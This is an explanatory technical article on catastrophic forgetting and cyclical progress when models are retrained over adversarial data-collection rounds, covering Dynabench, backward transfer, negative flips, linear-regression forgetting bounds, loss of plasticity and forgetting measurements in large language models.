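# Catastrophic forgetting and cyclical progress in models retrained over many rounds

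## Retraining in rounds and how its losses are measured

Catastrophic forgetting is a large loss in a machine-learning model's performance on earlier data caused by training on later data. It is an old problem in neural network research, and it bears on the common practice of improving models in rounds. In one round, people or programs look for examples that the current model gets wrong, then developers retrain the model on those examples and test the result. The next round repeats the search against the retrained model. Choosing examples because the current model fails on them is called adversarial selection.

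New training data in this procedure targets the model's weaknesses, but retraining can also damage abilities the model already had. A weakness that developers fixed in an early round may return in a later one. This pattern is called cyclical progress: every round brings a gain, but the gains do not accumulate.

Most measurements of forgetting come from continual learning, the study of training on a sequence of data distributions while trying to keep what the model learned from earlier ones. Researchers usually fix the order of the tasks in advance. Their results may or may not apply to adversarial rounds, where each new batch of data depends on the last model's mistakes.

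### One round, step by step

A sentiment classifier that labels restaurant reviews as positive or negative may handle plain reviews well but fail on sarcasm. Suppose an annotator, someone paid to write or label examples, types "Wonderful, only ninety minutes for a cold pizza", and the classifier labels it positive, presumably because of the first word. The annotator then writes more sarcastic reviews like it. Annotators can also try the reverse, writing positive reviews that sound negative. Meta AI's *Introducing Dynabench* (2020), the launch post for a platform that runs such rounds, gives the example of a happy review that begins "The tacos are to die for!" and complains that "it stinks" not to be able to return soon, which the annotator hopes the classifier will label negative.

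Next, other people check the labels, because an annotator who wants to fool a model has a reason to write examples that are merely confusing. If the model's answer was actually correct, or if readers disagree about it, retraining on the example teaches the model an error. The platform's paper, *Dynabench* (Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues, 2021), therefore reports a validated error rate, which is the number of model errors that other people confirmed divided by the number of examples that annotators entered. The rate was 35% for sentiment (19,975 examples over three rounds) and 43.9% for hate speech (41,255 examples over four rounds).

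The developers then add some of the verified examples to the training data and keep the rest as that round's test set. They retrain the classifier, test it, and give it to the annotators, who find that sarcasm no longer works as well and start looking for other tactics.

### What the model trains on in each round

"Retrain" covers several procedures with quite different risks. The one that takes the least compute is to continue training the last model on new data only. Training starts from the previous round's weights (the numerical settings inside the network that training adjusts) and uses only the new sarcastic reviews. The data includes no ordinary reviews, so this training does not penalize the classifier for mistakes on them.

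Developers can also continue training the last model on all data, mixing the sarcastic reviews with everything from earlier rounds. Or they can restart from the base model, the one they had before the first round, and train that on all data. Both are forms of cumulative training, which means retraining in each round on all data collected so far. Cumulative training takes more compute with every round, and restarting takes more than continuing because it discards the training already done on the old examples. The advantage of restarting is that the result doesn't depend on the order in which the data arrived.

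A small experiment by Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, shows how much the order of training data can matter. They built twenty tasks from images of handwritten digits, rotating the digits by a different fixed angle for each task, with 1,000 examples per task. Training a small network for five passes instead of one raised its average accuracy from 83% to 89% when all twenty tasks were shuffled together, but lowered it from 53% to 43% when the network learned the tasks one after another. These were tiny networks on a toy problem, and nobody chose the rotations because the network failed on them, but the experiment separates the effect of order from the effect of the data themselves.

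Dynabench retrained its models on earlier data as well as new data. For hate speech, the first model was trained on 470,000 hateful and abusive statements, and each later one on that set plus the content from all prior rounds. For natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither), the models that annotators attacked in the second and third rounds had been trained on standard datasets and all earlier adversarial data. The question-answering model was likewise trained on first-round examples and an ordinary dataset.

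### The worry about cyclical progress

Kiela and colleagues list cyclical "progress" among the objections to their platform. They write that improved models might forget things that were relevant in earlier rounds because annotators focus too much on one particular weakness.

Further rounds of the restaurant example show how this might happen. In the second round, annotators hear that sarcasm fools the classifier, and nearly all the new examples are sarcastic. The retrained classifier treats enthusiasm in general as a sign of a negative review and begins to mislabel sincere raves. In the third round, annotators discover this and write thousands of sincere raves. Retraining on these makes the classifier treat enthusiasm as positive again, so by the fourth round it mislabels "Wonderful, only ninety minutes for a cold pizza" as it did at the start. Each round's report would look fine, since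 each model does well on the examples its makers had just collected.

As a remedy, Kiela and colleagues recommend testing on all rounds, along with any good static test set that exists, possibly with a discount that gives recent rounds more weight. Researchers tend to assume that the latest round makes the best test, but Kiela and colleagues compare this to software engineering, where it would be foolish to throw away old tests just because somebody has written new ones. The static sets are needed because annotators wrote every round set to fool some model, so a decline on ordinary reviews might not show up in any of them. Kiela and colleagues cite a question-answering study in which training on adversarial data alone hurt performance on ordinary data.

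They also suggest that, if earlier rounds count, annotators will in the limit fix any bias of the model by exploiting it. This is more a hope than a result. It leaves open how many rounds the limit takes, and it assumes that annotators keep returning to old weaknesses after the model has stopped failing on them. Testing on old rounds doesn't itself prevent forgetting, but it lets developers detect a loss and then reject the new model or change how they train it.

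Catastrophic forgetting and cyclical progress can each occur without the other. Suppose that three rounds of retraining on English reviews ruin a classifier's handling of French ones, which it had learned before the first round. This is catastrophic forgetting, but the gains on the weaknesses that the rounds set out to fix still add up if those weaknesses all stay fixed. Now suppose that a team restarts from the base model each time and trains only on the newest batch. The sarcasm weakness that the second round fixed returns in the third model, which has forgotten nothing because it never saw the second round's sarcastic reviews. A method that protects old weights would therefore not help this team. Both problems also differ from model collapse, in which, as Xie and Hu (2026) explain in *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures*, generative models degrade over successive generations because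 they train on data that models generated.

### The cross-round table

The cross-round table records every model's score on every round's test set. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato introduced the same construction for sequences of tasks. The entry R(t,i) is the score on test set i after round t, so the rows are models in order of age and the columns are test sets. The invented example below has three rounds, with scores in per cent.

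| | Set 1 | Set 2 | Set 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 80 | 30 | 40 |
| After round 2 | 65 | 78 | 35 |
| After round 3 | 74 | 60 | 79 |

The diagonal holds each model's score on its own round's test set (80, 78 and 79). A team that tests only on the newest set would see only these scores and conclude that every round succeeded. The entries to the right of the diagonal come from models that had not yet trained on that round's data. They tend to be low in adversarial rounds because annotators wrote each set to fool the previous round's model, but they need not be zero, since a test set may also include examples that failed to fool it. The entries below the diagonal record forgetting.

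Lopez-Paz and Ranzato condense them into one figure, backward transfer (BWT), the average change in the score on earlier test sets between first learning them and the end of training. With T rounds in all:

BWT = [1/(T−1)] Σ over i<T of (R(T,i) − R(i,i))

In the table above, the score on set 1 fell from 80 to 74 and the score on set 2 from 78 to 60. These changes of −6 and −18 average −12. The model would seem successful if judged only by its score of 79 on the newest set, despite this loss on the earlier sets. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato identify large negative BWT with catastrophic forgetting, though they set no threshold for "large". On a test set of 500 examples, a score near 80 has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a drop of two or three points in one cell may be noise.

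The model's average accuracy over all three sets rose from 50 after the first round to about 59 after the second and 71 after the third, even though its BWT was −12. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato report average accuracy next to BWT because a model can forget a good deal and still improve overall. Their digit experiment shows why both figures are needed. The network that took the tasks in sequence had a BWT of −8 points with one pass per task and −40 with five, partly because the network with one pass had learned less and so had less to forget. A set of separate small networks, one per task, had a BWT of zero by construction, but with one pass its average accuracy was only 56%.

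BWT also uses only the diagonal and the last row, so it leaves out changes in between, which matter for cycles. In the table, the score on set 1 fell to 65 after the second round and then partly recovered. Computed after two rounds, BWT would be −15, entirely from set 1. After the third round it is −12, mostly from set 2. The small change in BWT doesn't show this shift in losses from one set to the other.

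A returning weakness is easier to find by reading down a column. The score starts low, rises when the model trains on that round's data, and then falls again. Set 2 is a mild case. Its score rises from 30 to 78 and then falls to 60, so the third round undid 18 of the 48 points gained in the second. The next table, also invented, is closer to a full cycle, with annotators attacking with sarcasm in odd rounds and sincere raves in even ones.

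| | Set 1 (sarcasm) | Set 2 (raves) | Set 3 (sarcasm) | Set 4 (raves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After round 1 | 80 | 35 | 75 | 38 |
| After round 2 | 42 | 79 | 36 | 74 |
| After round 3 | 77 | 40 | 80 | 37 |
| After round 4 | 41 | 76 | 39 | 81 |

The diagonal is again reassuring, at 80, 79, 80 and 81, but the average of each row barely changes over four rounds, going from 57 to about 59, so the gains do not add up. In the upper right half of the table, the first model scores 75 on set 3, which did not exist when developers trained that model, while the second model scores 36. When an old model handles the newest failures better than its successor does, that is good evidence that those failures are a returning weakness rather than a newly discovered one. To get such scores, a team must save a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, from every round and run the old checkpoints on each new test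 set.

How a team combines scores from different rounds also affects how much forgetting it sees. Kiela and colleagues do not specify the size of their recency discount. If each set in the three-round table counts half as much as the next newer one, the final model's weighted score is about 73, close to the plain average of 71. If each counts a tenth as much, the score is 77, close to the 79 on the newest set alone, and the 18-point loss on set 2 is barely visible. A discount may be reasonable when old attacks are no longer used, but a steep one hides the forgetting that testing on all rounds is meant to reveal.

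### Negative flips

Each cell of a cross-round table is an average over test examples, so it can stay the same even when the model gets different examples right. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) introduced the term "negative flip" for an example that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. A positive flip is the reverse. The negative flip rate is the fraction of all test examples that are negative flips. The change in accuracy equals the positive flip rate minus the negative flip rate, so accuracy stays steady when the two rates are about equal, even if both are large.

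Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, measured a clear case. They put 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, to two language models from Meta, the 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 and its successor Llama-3.1. Accuracy fell by 0.6 percentage points, which most people would read as no change. But of the 951 questions that the older model had answered correctly, the newer one got 277 wrong, or 29.1%. For the average to hold, about 259 other questions must have flipped from wrong to right. Nearly 18% of the test changed status behind a difference of 0.6 points. (Sheng and Lu divide by the questions that the old model got right. Over all 3,000 questions, as Yan and colleagues count, the rate is 9.2%.)

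This was an ordinary version update by a company, with no adversarial rounds. The older model got under a third of the questions right, and some of those correct answers were probably lucky guesses, so the 277 flips may not all be lost knowledge. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert and colleagues, 2025) corrects for luck by assuming that a model which does not know an answer picks at random among the k options. Two models that guess at random on yes-or-no questions would then show 25% negative flips. In general, the share of negative flips to expect from luck is (1 − old accuracy)/(k − 1) × (1 − new accuracy). MMLU-Pro has up to ten options per question, and with k = 10 the formula gives about 5.2% of the test, or some 157 of the 277 flips. That estimate is likely too high, because it treats the two models' guesses as independent, and closely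 related models probably make many of the same guesses.

Harmon and colleagues apply the correction to a measure of forgetting that they count example by example. They reason that learning one American president does not make up for forgetting another, which is a good argument for tests of knowledge. (They use "backward transfer" for the share of answers that turn from wrong to right, which differs from BWT as defined above.) The argument is weaker for the sentiment classifier, because one sarcastic review is much like another and people care about the average on a set of them. It is strong again when users depend on particular inputs that used to work.

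Flips also occur when the data has not changed. Yan and colleagues trained the same network twice on the same images from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The two runs had error rates of 30.24% and 30.29%, yet 6.44% of the test images were negative flips from the first run to the second. Neither run had seen any later data, so these flips were not caused by forgetting. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy (2026)* describes a similar pattern when developers revise only the instructions in a language model's prompt: the model gets some examples right that it used to fail, and fails others that it used to get right.

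Measuring losses from retraining in rounds requires comparing an old model with one trained on the old data plus more. *Targeting Negative Flips in Active Learning using Validation Sets* (2024) applies the negative flip rate to models of this kind, and Schumann, Mansimov and colleagues used it to compare the two forms of cumulative training in *Backward Compatibility During Data Updates by Weight Interpolation* (2023). On MASSIVE, a dataset of requests to a voice assistant, they trained a model on 1,000 requests, added 500 more, and retrained on all 1,500, repeating everything ten times with different random seeds. Accuracy on 4,000 test requests rose from 81.8% to practically the same level with both methods, 83.4% when they restarted from the base model and 83.2% when they continued from the old one. However, negative flips made up 3.3% of the test requests after restarting and 2.8% after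 continuing. The gap was wider on banking queries, with 3.0% after restarting and 1.6% after continuing.

Keeping all the old data protected average performance, but individual examples could still flip from right to wrong, somewhat more often after a restart. Schumann and colleagues attribute the difference to how far the new model's weights end up from the old model's. On MASSIVE, that distance was three times as large after restarting as after continuing. Continuing had no such advantage when the update added a new category of news article to a topic classifier. There, continuing gave 4.2% negative flips and restarting gave 3.5%, with overlapping margins of error. Schumann's and Yan's teams both devised training methods that reduce negative flips.

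A team that wants to know how many of its flips are due to the new data would benefit from first training a control, a second model on the old data with a different random seed, and counting the flips between it and the old model.

The same control helps avoid overinterpreting scores on the newest test set in a cross-round table. In the ImageNet runs of Yan and colleagues, the second network made almost exactly as many errors as the first, so about 6.4% of the images must have flipped from wrong to right. If a test set had contained only the images the first network got wrong, which were 30.24% of the total, the first network would have scored zero and the second about 21%, even though the second had learned nothing that the first had not. Adversarial selection builds test sets in much this way, so some of each round's gain on its own newest set may come from this selection effect.

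## How learning new examples overwrites old ones

Chance differences between training runs explain some of the losses in a cross-round table, but not the loss of a skill after training on new data. A neural network can lose a skill this way because it uses the same weights for everything it does. Retraining the restaurant classifier on sarcastic reviews changes the weights it also uses to classify sincere ones.

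### When a step on new data raises the old loss

Training lowers a loss, a number that measures how wrong the model's outputs are on some data. The gradient of the loss, written g, lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased a little, so training moves the weights against it. One step on new data takes the weights from w to w − ηg_new, where the learning rate η sets the size of the step. For a small step, the loss on the old data becomes approximately

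L_old(w − ηg_new) ≈ L_old(w) − η⟨g_old, g_new⟩

The angle brackets stand for the inner product, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds up the results. The step on new data also lowers the old loss if the product is positive, but raises it if the product is negative, because the gradients then point in opposing directions.

In a linear model, whose output is a weighted sum of its inputs, the inner product splits into simpler parts. Let the error e be the output minus the target, and the loss ½e². The gradient on an example x is then e times x, so

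⟨g_old, g_new⟩ = e_old × e_new × ⟨x_old, x_new⟩

Two examples that share no input features do not affect each other. If they overlap (a positive ⟨x_old, x_new⟩), correcting the model's error on one helps the other when both errors have the same sign and hurts it when the signs are opposite. Suppose a classifier scores reviews by adding up word weights. It scores a sincere rave slightly too low and a sarcastic complaint much too high, and both contain "wonderful". Correcting the complaint's score lowers the weight of "wonderful", which pushes the rave's score down further.

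### A model with two weights

In a simple example, a model with weights (w₁, w₂) outputs w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for an input (x₁, x₂) and is trained on two tasks of one example each. Task 1 has the input (1, 0) and the target 1. Task 2 has the input (0.8, 0.6) and the target 1.4. The weights (1, 1) solve both. Training starts with weights (0, 0) and runs on one task at a time until the error on that task is zero.

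Each gradient points along its task's input, so training on task 1 raises w₁ to 1 and leaves w₂ unchanged. With weights (1, 0), the output for task 2 is 0.8, which is 0.6 too low. Training on task 2 adds 0.6 times that task's input to the weights, moving them to (1.48, 0.36). The output for task 1 is now 1.48, which is 0.48 too high. The table shows the results through a second pass.

| After training on | Weights | Error on task 1 | Error on task 2 | Distance from (1, 1) |
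|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | (0, 0) | 1 | 1.4 | 1.41 |
| task 1 | (1, 0) | 0 | 0.6 | 1 |
| task 2 | (1.48, 0.36) | 0.48 | 0 | 0.8 |
| task 1 again | (1, 0.36) | 0 | 0.384 | 0.64 |
| task 2 again | (1.307, 0.590) | 0.307 | 0 | 0.512 |

After the second pass, the error on task 1 is 0.307, which is 0.64 times the error after the first pass. Each further pass multiplies it by 0.64 again, so it is below 0.01 after ten passes. The factor is the square of 0.8, the cosine of the angle between the two inputs. The errors shrink toward zero because every fit brings the weights closer to the joint solution (last column), even when it increases the error on the other task.

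At (1, 0) the formula predicts no change in the loss on task 1, because the error on that task is zero and so g_old is zero. But one step on task 2 with η = 0.1 moves the weights to (1.048, 0.036), where the output for task 1 is 0.048 too high and the output for task 2 is 0.54 too low. The inner product of the gradients is now −0.021, and every further step on task 2 raises the loss on task 1. A team that compared gradients only on a freshly trained model would therefore miss the conflict.

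Training could have solved task 2 without forgetting task 1. The weights that solve task 2 form a line, and one point on it, (1, 1), also solves task 1. Gradient descent started at (1, 0) and stopped at the nearest point on the line, which is 0.6 away, while (1, 1) is 1 away. Changing only w₂ would have led to (1, 1) without affecting task 1 along the way. Gradient projection, a method for limiting forgetting, uses this idea.

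### Three causes of a lost skill

The errors in this example shrink to zero only because a single set of weights fits all the examples. Suppose instead that a model with a single weight w and output wx is trained alternately on two examples that both have input 1 but have targets 1 and −1. Training sets w to 1, then to −1, and keeps switching between them. Each round fits the current example perfectly and leaves an error of 2 on the other. Training on both at once gives w = 0, which leaves an error of 1 on each.

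The cycle between sarcasm and sincere raves has this form if the classifier only measures enthusiasm, because the two kinds of review are then the same input with opposite labels. Suppose the model gets a second input, equal to 1 when the review mentions something bad, such as a cold pizza. The rave becomes (1, 0) with target 1, the complaint becomes (1, 1) with target −1, and the weights (1, −2) fit both exactly. If the model trains on them in turn, its output for the rave is still off by 1 after the first pass, but the error halves with every pass after that.

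A model may also lack the capacity to fit examples that do not contradict each other. A single weight w cannot fit both the input 1 with target 1 and the input 2 with target 1, because the first needs w = 1 and the second needs w = 0.5. Alternating between the examples therefore produces another endless cycle. Adding a constant term to the model would let it fit both.

A model may lose a skill because it has too little capacity, because labels conflict, or because the optimiser moves away from a joint solution it could have kept. Training a model on all the data at once helps identify the cause. If that model handles both old and new examples, a joint solution exists and the order of training caused the loss. If it does not, the team can try a larger model or richer inputs. These may fix a lack of capacity, but no model can be right about both of two identical reviews with opposite labels.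 With real data, a large model can memorise mislabelled training examples, so the comparison should use examples the model has not trained on.

### The early experiments

*Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research on the problem, describes the best-known early experiment, which Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen ran in 1989. They taught a small network the 17 addition facts for the number one (1+1 to 9+1 and 1+2 to 1+9) until it answered them all correctly. They then trained it on the 17 facts for the number two (2+1 to 2+9 and 1+2 to 9+2). Within five learning trials on the new facts, correct answers on the old ones fell from 100% to 20%. They fell to 1% after ten trials and to zero after 15.

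McCloskey and Cohen found catastrophic interference only when a network learned addition facts sequentially, not when old and new facts were mixed together. Because the facts don't contradict each other, this suggests that the optimiser causes the interference. They also trained a network on a task from a 1959 study, in which people learned to pair nonsense syllables with adjectives, such as "dax" with "regal", and then learned new adjectives for the same syllables. The network forgot the old pairs abruptly, whereas people forgot them gradually.

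Ratcliff (1990), in *Connectionist models of recognition memory*, found similarly rapid forgetting in networks trained on items one after another. He also found that the networks' ability to tell trained items from new ones either declined or went up and down as they learned more.

French traces the problem to the shared weights that also let a network generalise. He treats it as an extreme case of the trade-off between stability and plasticity, in which a learning system has to respond to new input without letting it disrupt what the system has already learned. Many early remedies reduced the overlap between the network's internal representations, for instance by letting only a few units respond to each input. In the gradient formula, this pushes the inner product towards zero. But overlap also lets the classifier apply what it learns from one sarcastic review to the next, and French reports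 that sparse representations reduced interference while making generalisation worse.

French argues that new data is most likely to cause catastrophic forgetting when its inputs are very similar to old ones but need quite different outputs. A sarcastic review written to resemble a rave fits this description, so there is some reason to expect adversarial rounds to cause more interference than an arbitrary sequence of tasks. However, French's evidence comes from small networks and fixed lists of patterns.

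His review also describes two more encouraging findings. McRae and Hetherington found that catastrophic interference disappeared when they first trained a network on random samples from a highly regular domain, because later examples then resembled what the network already knew. And a network that answers every old question wrongly may relearn the answers much faster than it first learned them, which suggests that it keeps much of the skill. Later work showed that networks sometimes lose more of the skill than this. A returning weakness could therefore take little retraining to fix in one system and much more in another, even if both score zero on the same test.

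### How bad forgetting can get in linear regression

Evron, Moroshko and colleagues (2022), in *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?*, worked out how much forgetting the optimiser alone can cause. Their setting extends the two-weight example to d weights and T tasks. Each task has fewer independent examples than the model has weights, so infinitely many weight settings fit it perfectly. They assume that at least one setting fits all the tasks perfectly, which rules out conflicting labels and lack of capacity as causes of forgetting. The weights start at zero, and the model trains to convergence on one task at a time, without access to the others. Forgetting after k such steps is the average squared error on the tasks the model has seen, scaled so that the maximum is 1.

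As in the example, each fit moves the weights to the nearest solution of the current task. This move is a projection, and it never takes the weights further from a solution that all the tasks share. *The Ideal Continual Learner* (2023) covers the special case where one task has as many independent examples as the model has weights. That task has only one solution, which must be the shared one, so a model that reaches it fits every task and won't forget any of them in later training. Forgetting in this setting therefore happens because many solutions fit the new data, and most of them don't fit the old data.

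How much the model forgets depends on the angle between tasks. For two tasks separated by a single angle θ, Evron and colleagues show that forgetting after n passes over both is at most

½ (cos²θ)^(2n−1) (1 − cos²θ)

The two-weight example reaches this limit exactly. With cos θ = 0.8, the formula gives 0.115 after one pass, which is the average of the squared errors, 0.48² on task 1 and zero on task 2. After one pass, forgetting is greatest when the two inputs are 45 degrees apart and zero when they coincide or are at right angles. More passes change which angles cause the most forgetting. If the second input is turned to 45 degrees and its target keeps (1, 1) as the joint solution, the error on task 1 is 0.5 after one pass and 0.001 after ten. At 10 degrees, the error is 0.17 after one pass and still 0.13 after ten, because each fit barely moves the weights towards (1, 1).

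Researchers disagree about whether similar tasks cause more forgetting than dissimilar ones. An earlier analysis by Doan and colleagues implied that they do. Evron and colleagues reply that this analysis relied on a loose bound, and that similar tasks become the worst case only after many repetitions. They also cite experiments by Ramasesh and colleagues in which large networks forgot little when tasks were very similar or very different.

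Evron and colleagues prove that when a model trains on three or more tasks in a repeating cycle, and the number of passes exceeds the number of tasks, forgetting is at most T²/√k and also at most T²d/k, where T is the number of tasks, k the number of steps and d the number of weights. Both bounds shrink to zero, so they don't call this forgetting catastrophic. They reserve that word for task orders whose worst case never shrinks to zero, which is more lenient than ordinary usage. With ten tasks, T²/√k drops below the maximum of 1 only after 10,000 steps, or 1,000 passes through the cycle, and for a model with millions of weights the other bound takes longer still. Forgetting in the worst cycle they construct is far below these bounds, at about T²/(65k). *Near-Optimal Last-Iterate Convergence of SGD in the Smooth Interpolation Regime* (Schliserman and Koren, 2026) reports that later work has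 produced tight bounds for the cyclic Kaczmarz method, an old way of solving linear equations by successive projections that works like this kind of training.

All of this requires the old tasks to come back. If each task comes only once, in an order designed to do harm, Evron and colleagues prove that forgetting can get arbitrarily close to 1 when the sequence is long enough. A variation on the two-weight example shows how. Suppose that after task 1, the input turns by one degree with each new task, and (1, 1) always satisfies the target. The model is wrong by less than 0.02 on every new task, and each fit removes that small error. After ninety new tasks, the weights are about (1.99, 1). The output for task 1 is then 1.99 where 1 is correct, nearly as large an error as before any training. The ninety corrections have moved the weights around the joint solution but hardly any closer to it.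 In Evron and colleagues' own construction, most of the tasks lie close to the first one, so the model is wrong on nearly all of them at the end.

A random order avoids this outcome. *From Continual Learning to SGD and Back* (2025) shows that expected forgetting after k tasks in random order is at most about 7/k^(1/4), even when no task occurs twice. For tasks drawn at random with repetition, Schliserman and Koren list improvements to the proven rate in quick succession, from 1/k^(1/4) to 1/k^(3/4) and then 1/k. *Optimal Rates in Continual Linear Regression via Increasing Regularization* (2025) cites a lower bound of order 1/k for any continual-learning method, so the 1/k rate cannot be improved in general.

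The same work describes random orders as a good model of non-adversarial task sequences, so these guarantees do not cover rounds in which annotators look for the current model's failures. *Are Greedy Task Orderings Better Than Random in Continual Linear Regression?* (2025) studies a somewhat closer case, in which dissimilar tasks are deliberately placed next to each other, and finds that such orders may fail catastrophically if each task comes only once. This is at most an analogy, because annotators do not pick from a fixed list of tasks by a greedy rule, but it shows that a sequence can be harmful even if nobody designed it to cause forgetting.

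### What carries over to deep networks

The gradient formula holds for any model with a smooth loss, provided the step is small. In a deep network, the gradient of the output with respect to the weights replaces the vector x. This gradient changes as the network learns, so the overlap between two examples can change even though their inputs stay the same. Two reviews that hardly affect each other early in training may interfere strongly later, and the "angle between tasks" can shift from one round to the next.

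Very wide networks are an exception under training conditions that theorists call the kernel regime. Their weights move so little that the overlaps stay almost constant and the network behaves like a linear model. Evron and colleagues note that their results apply in this regime, and that a joint solution is a reasonable assumption for a network with so many weights. *On the Theory of Continual Learning with Gradient Descent for Neural Networks* (2025) proves limits on forgetting in the kernel regime that depend jointly on the network's width, the number of examples in later tasks, and how early training stops. Networks that learn useful new features during training are outside the regime by definition.

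Classification needs a separate analysis because a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary. *Continual Learning in Linear Classification on Separable Data* (2023) shows that training a linear classifier with a very weak penalty on large weights also amounts to a series of projections. It proves a bound of 2T²/√k when tasks repeat in a cycle, but leaves open whether a comparable universal bound exists when they come in random order. *Convergence of Continual Learning in Homogeneous Deep Networks* (2026) extends the projection analysis to deep classifiers in which multiplying all the weights by a factor multiplies the output by a fixed power of that factor. Assuming that a joint solution exists is milder for these networks than for linear ones, since a sufficiently expressive network can fit almost any finite dataset.

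The steady approach to a joint solution is the main property of linear models that deep networks do not automatically share. In a linear model, the solutions of each task form a flat set, such as the line in the two-weight example, and moving to the nearest point on a flat set never increases the distance to any other point on it. In a deep network, these sets can be curved. For example, a network with two layers of one weight each has the output w₁w₂x, so its solutions for the input 1 and target 1 form the curve w₁w₂ = 1. Moving to the nearest point on a curve can take the weights further from a solution that all tasks share.

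Distance in weight space may be a poor guide to how much a network forgets. French describes experiments by Kolen and Pollack on a network with only nine weights, where tiny changes to the starting weights made an enormous difference to training time. He concludes that the landscape contains "weight cliffs", where even a short move can ruin earlier learning. The linear bounds do not settle how much large modern networks forget, so this has to be measured.

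### Loss of plasticity

A network can also become worse at learning new data, which researchers call loss of plasticity. Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this in *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning*, using a long sequence of tasks built from ImageNet photographs. Each task was to tell apart a new pair of object types, such as cats and houses, and the tasks did not get harder over time. Dohare and colleagues tested the network on new images from each task just after training on it, so forgetting of earlier tasks did not affect the scores.

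The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, their performance had fallen substantially at every learning rate, to below or just above that of a linear network. *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023), an earlier version of the work, reports a drop from 89% to 77%.

In a second experiment, Dohare and colleagues compared two ways of doing cumulative training: continuing from the last model and restarting. They trained an image classifier on five classes, then added five more at a time until it had all 100, and kept training on the old classes throughout. At first the continued network did better than one that started afresh on the same data. After 40 classes it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Schumann and colleagues had found fewer negative flips from continuing in most of their comparisons,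 but they studied a single update, and the advantage may not last over many.

In the networks that lost plasticity, many units became almost permanently inactive and the remaining ones grew less diverse. Penalising large weights helped, and so did small random changes to the weights. The most successful method, continual backpropagation, keeps resetting a small fraction of little-used units to random values. Wang, Dai and colleagues write in *The Dual Nature of Plasticity Loss in Deep Continual Learning* (2025) that researchers still do not understand well enough why random changes help.

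Forgetting and loss of plasticity can occur separately. The linear models of Evron and colleagues can forget nearly everything yet fit every new task perfectly. *Plastic Learning with Deep Fourier Features* (2024) gives theoretical and experimental evidence that linear networks keep their plasticity even when they are deep. *Loss of Plasticity in Continual Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) found that changing the activation function (the rule that turns a unit's input into its output) reduced plasticity loss in game-playing agents but did not resolve catastrophic interference.

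Unlike forgetting, loss of plasticity lowers the diagonal of a cross-round table. Harder test sets would lower it too, so a fair check is to compare the continued model with one that restarts from the base model on the same data. In the 100-class experiment, the decline began only after the eighth stage of training, so plasticity loss was probably not the main problem in Dynabench's three or four rounds. It is a greater risk when a system keeps training the same weights for dozens of rounds.

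## How much modern models forget when trained in sequence

Large language models are first pretrained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. Developers then fine-tune them, often in several stages, by training them further on smaller and more specific data. French's review gave some reason to hope that a network with broad early training would forget little afterwards. Two sets of 2023 measurements on large language models were discouraging. Later measurements generally show less forgetting, though part of the difference comes from what researchers trained the models on and how they scored the answers.

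### The measurements of 2023

In *An Empirical Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models of 1 to 7 billion parameters on five writing tasks in a fixed order: simplifying text, writing empathetic dialogue, asking questions, giving explanations and composing headlines. After each task, they tested the models on things the five tasks did not teach, such as the school and university subjects in MMLU, a four-option multiple-choice test. Their forgetting score is the drop from a model's starting result, as a percentage of that result, averaged over the five rounds of testing. For the BLOOMZ models, forgetting on MMLU rose from 9.5% at 1.1 billion parameters to 18.4% at 7.1 billion, and Luo and colleagues concluded that larger models in this range forget more.

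They also suggested that the larger models fell further because they had more to lose. On MMLU this may be the whole explanation. Guessing earns 25%, the smallest model started at 27.2%, and all four sizes finished between 23.8% and 25.6%. RACE, a reading comprehension test that also has four options, leaves more room for comparison. The last column of the table is the drop divided by the number of points the starting score was above 25%.

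| BLOOMZ size | RACE score before | RACE score after | Share of above-chance score lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 billion | 36.8 | 27.3 | 81% |
| 1.7 billion | 42.7 | 30.1 | 71% |
| 3 billion | 48.3 | 31.4 | 73% |
| 7.1 billion | 48.8 | 33.1 | 66% |

By this measure, the smallest model lost the most. The finding that forgetting grows with size therefore depends heavily on the metric, at least for these two tests. The losses are severe at every size.

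Luo and colleagues also report that earlier instruction tuning (fine-tuning on varied instructions with example answers) protects against later forgetting. On reading comprehension, LLaMA-7B fell from 41.4% to 27.6%, while Alpaca, the same model after instruction tuning, fell only from 44.5% to 37.6%. But in their other pair, the instruction-tuned model lost more. BLOOM fell about 7 points and BLOOMZ, its instruction-tuned version, fell nearly 16, although BLOOMZ still finished slightly ahead.

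*TRACE* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) introduced a benchmark that became a common test of forgetting in language models. It has eight tasks with 5,000 training examples each: detecting opinions in Chinese posts, classifying central-bank statements, summarising council meetings, completing Python code, answering school science questions, solving two kinds of arithmetic problem, and simplifying German news. When Wang and colleagues trained all the weights of five chat models on these tasks in sequence, BWT ranged from −5.9 to −15.4 points. They divide the summed changes in score by the number of tasks, while Lopez-Paz and Ranzato divide by one fewer, so the usual formula would give −6.7 to −17.6.

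TRACE also tested LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains small matrices added to them. For four of the five models, LoRA caused much more forgetting of the eight tasks than training all the weights did, with BWT between −23.7 and −45.7. The 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 chat model ended with an average score of 12.7, compared with 38.9 before this training, when it had only six worked examples in its prompt. But training all the weights did more damage to general abilities that TRACE does not teach, so a team that measures only one kind of forgetting could easily pick the wrong method.

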